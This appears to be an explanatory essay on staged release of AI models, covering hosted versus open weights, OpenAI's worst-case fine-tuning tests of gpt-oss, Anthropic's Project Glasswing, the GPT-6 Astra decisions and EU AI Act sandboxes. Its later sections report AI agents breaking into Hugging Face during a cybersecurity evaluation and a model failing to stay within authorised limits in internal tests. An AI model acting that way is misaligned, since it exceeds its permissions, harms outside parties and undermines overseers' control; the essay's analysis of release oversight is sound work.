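| Type of release | What the developer can withdraw | What it cannot withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access: the public uses the model on computers that the developer controls | Access for everyone, at once | Harm already done, and anything users have learned or made |
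| Restricted access: only chosen partners use it | Partners' access | The same, for a smaller group |
| Published weights: anyone can download the model's learned parameters | The developer's own copy | Every copy that other people have kept |

In the invented example, where only release reveals the truth, a hosted release is worth 7.1 if withdrawing the model removes 90 per cent of the damage. Withdrawing published weights may remove almost none of the damage, and the release is then worth only 2, like any other irreversible full release.

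With hosted access, a developer can also monitor requests and correct a fault for every user. Some of the damage may still be permanent. For example, switching off a chatbot would not teach pupils the skills they had failed to learn while using it. A hosted model's weights can also leak. Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

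Published weights are the closest AI equivalent to an organism that spreads. Bengio and colleagues explain that deleting copies from websites stops many casual users, but determined people can usually keep a copy or find another. Developers cannot make anyone install a correction, and users can remove safeguards more easily than they can from a hosted model. Publication also has benefits, since people can adapt a model to neglected languages, keep private data on their own machines and look for flaws. Outside researchers may therefore learn more from published weights, but the developer sees less of how people use them.

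OpenAI faced this choice in August 2025, when it published the weights of two models called gpt-oss. Developers had usually reported how often the released version of a model refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that these reports don't show what attackers might do to the model after release. OpenAI's team therefore made private versions of the larger model as capable as it could in biology and cybersecurity. It compared these with other companies' open models and with o3, a hosted OpenAI model.

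Overall, the altered versions performed below o3 on OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the altered versions had not reached "High" capability, the level at which a model could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored as well as gpt-oss, or nearly as well. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available, and the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to go ahead.

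This kind of test is valuable because it shows a developer part of what a release would reveal while the developer can still decide against it. OpenAI did not alter the competing models in the same way, so if anything the comparison overstated how much gpt-oss added. The result may not last, because OpenAI used its best methods of 2025 and people will still have the weights when better methods exist.

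Comparing each release with existing models also makes it easy to overlook a gradual increase in risk, as Bengio and colleagues warn. If each of ten releases adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster, every developer can call its own contribution small, but together the releases add one percentage point.

### Was Project Glasswing a test?

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and withheld it from the public. Guerreiro and colleagues describe this restricted release, called Project Glasswing, as a way to learn about risks before wider deployment. They write that when they first presented their paper, people often found it implausible that firms would do this.

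Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives a different reason for limiting access, which was to let defenders find and fix serious security flaws before attackers could exploit them. Anthropic says it had already used the model to find thousands of these flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. The company gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, read the restriction as a way to give the software industry time to prepare.

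Anthropic's plan does not fit the economists' two-stage approval model well. The company knew about the main danger before the restricted release. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, so even excellent results would not have led to full release. It also planned to refine its new safeguards on a less dangerous Claude Opus model.

The choice of partners would also have made Glasswing a poor test for misuse. If 50 organisations that defend software did nothing malicious, Anthropic would learn almost nothing about what criminals would do, and adding another 50 defenders would help little. In Guerreiro and colleagues' formula, by contrast, the chance of learning about harms rises with the number of users.

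Their interpretation is still partly right. Anthropic promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned, and InfoQ (2026) reports that the findings will inform future Claude releases. But learning about the model's risks was at most a secondary purpose.

Glasswing also shows a benefit of delay that the economic argument leaves out. In Economic Policy's summary of Gans, the reason to pause is to learn about harms during the pause. Glasswing would be useful even if nobody learned more about the size of the risk, because defenders could reduce it. In the beet model, this would mean lowering the irreversible cost, I.

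Defenders have limited time to fix flaws. Anthropic later said that it expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. If defenders fixed a tenth of the remaining flaws every month, about 53 per cent would remain after six months and 28 per cent after a year. The benefit would be smaller if people were slow to install the fixes.

Some people suspected that Anthropic's announcement was made for publicity, as some had with GPT-2. InfoQ describes a Reddit discussion in which commenters compared the two announcements and debated whether Anthropic's was hype. The claims about the model come from Anthropic itself, but the company says that software maintainers have fixed the three flaws it described in detail, so the announcement contained more than a warning about what the model might do.

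On 6 October 2026 Anthropic announced an expanded programme with three levels of access for security professionals. Glasswing members will move to its Specialized Access tier, and the programme covers newer models, including Claude Mythos 5.1. The restricted release has therefore become a lasting system that gives different users different levels of access, whereas a staged trial would have ended in approval or withdrawal.

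### Internal use and the Astra decisions

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a stronger case of a limited release revealing what tests had missed. The model was designed to work on difficult problems for long periods, and its persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use, staff observed new kinds of failure. OpenAI paused access, built new tests based on these failures, improved its monitoring and then restored limited access.

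This is close to the good trial in the invented example. Few people used the model, they noticed the problem, and the company could stop them using it. OpenAI says the experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment. It supports small trials, but it is weak evidence for public release, because the company found the failures without releasing the model publicly.

A test can cause harm if its containment fails. METR (August 2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. As in the Wardang Island trial, the harm occurred during testing, before anyone had approved a release.

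OpenAI then had to decide how to release GPT-6 Astra. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it classified Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest on its scale. Bengio and colleagues summarise that level as the ability to create unprecedented routes to severe harm. OpenAI's framework calls for halting development of a model at that level until safeguards meet a matching standard.

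OpenAI first released Astra to a limited group of organisations on 3 September. Its *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) said that paying ChatGPT users would get access "over the coming days". The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. Axios (September 2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cybersecurity abilities.

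The first stage could therefore reveal obvious faults, but a few days was too short for slower harms to appear. Most of the evidence for the wider release had to come from earlier tests. After the wider release, the main protection was the restriction on what most users could do. OpenAI can still withdraw the hosted model or tighten its safeguards, but it cannot reverse an attack already carried out with it.

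Outsiders also have little control over such decisions. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to check, before release, a developer's judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI both assessed Astra's safeguards and stood to profit from the release.

Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. Contrary to Altman's remark, OpenAI learned about this risk without shipping the product. However, experience with earlier models may have helped the company design the tests, so the decision is not evidence that laboratories can find risks without any use of their models.

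### The EU's rules for tests in the real world

The EU's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which a company agrees on a plan with public authorities and develops or tests an AI system under their supervision for a limited time. The authorities can suspend the test if the company cannot adequately reduce a significant risk. The company remains liable for damage to other people, but the authorities will not fine it for breaching the Act if it follows the plan and their guidance in good faith.

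Companies do not have to go through a sandbox before selling their product, whereas the first stage in Guerreiro and colleagues' model is compulsory. Companies that choose to take part can use the results to help show that they comply with the Act.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, also allows companies to test certain high-risk systems outside a sandbox. These include software for choosing job applicants or assessing students. The company must submit a plan to the national authority for approval and generally get participants' informed consent. A test can last six months and be extended once by up to six more. The company must have a procedure for promptly recalling the system, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

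These conditions make the test easier to withdraw, but they also limit what it can reveal. If recruitment software unfairly rejects an applicant, people can reconsider the application during the test. It is much harder to tell within a year whether the same software, used by most employers, would keep some people out of work for a decade.

The EU has also delayed the full rules for high-risk systems. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). Until then, companies have less reason to seek supervised tests, because they can put many of these systems on the market without meeting the high-risk requirements. The testing rules also focus on systems with particular uses, such as recruitment, so they would not have determined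 whether OpenAI could release a general-purpose model like Astra.
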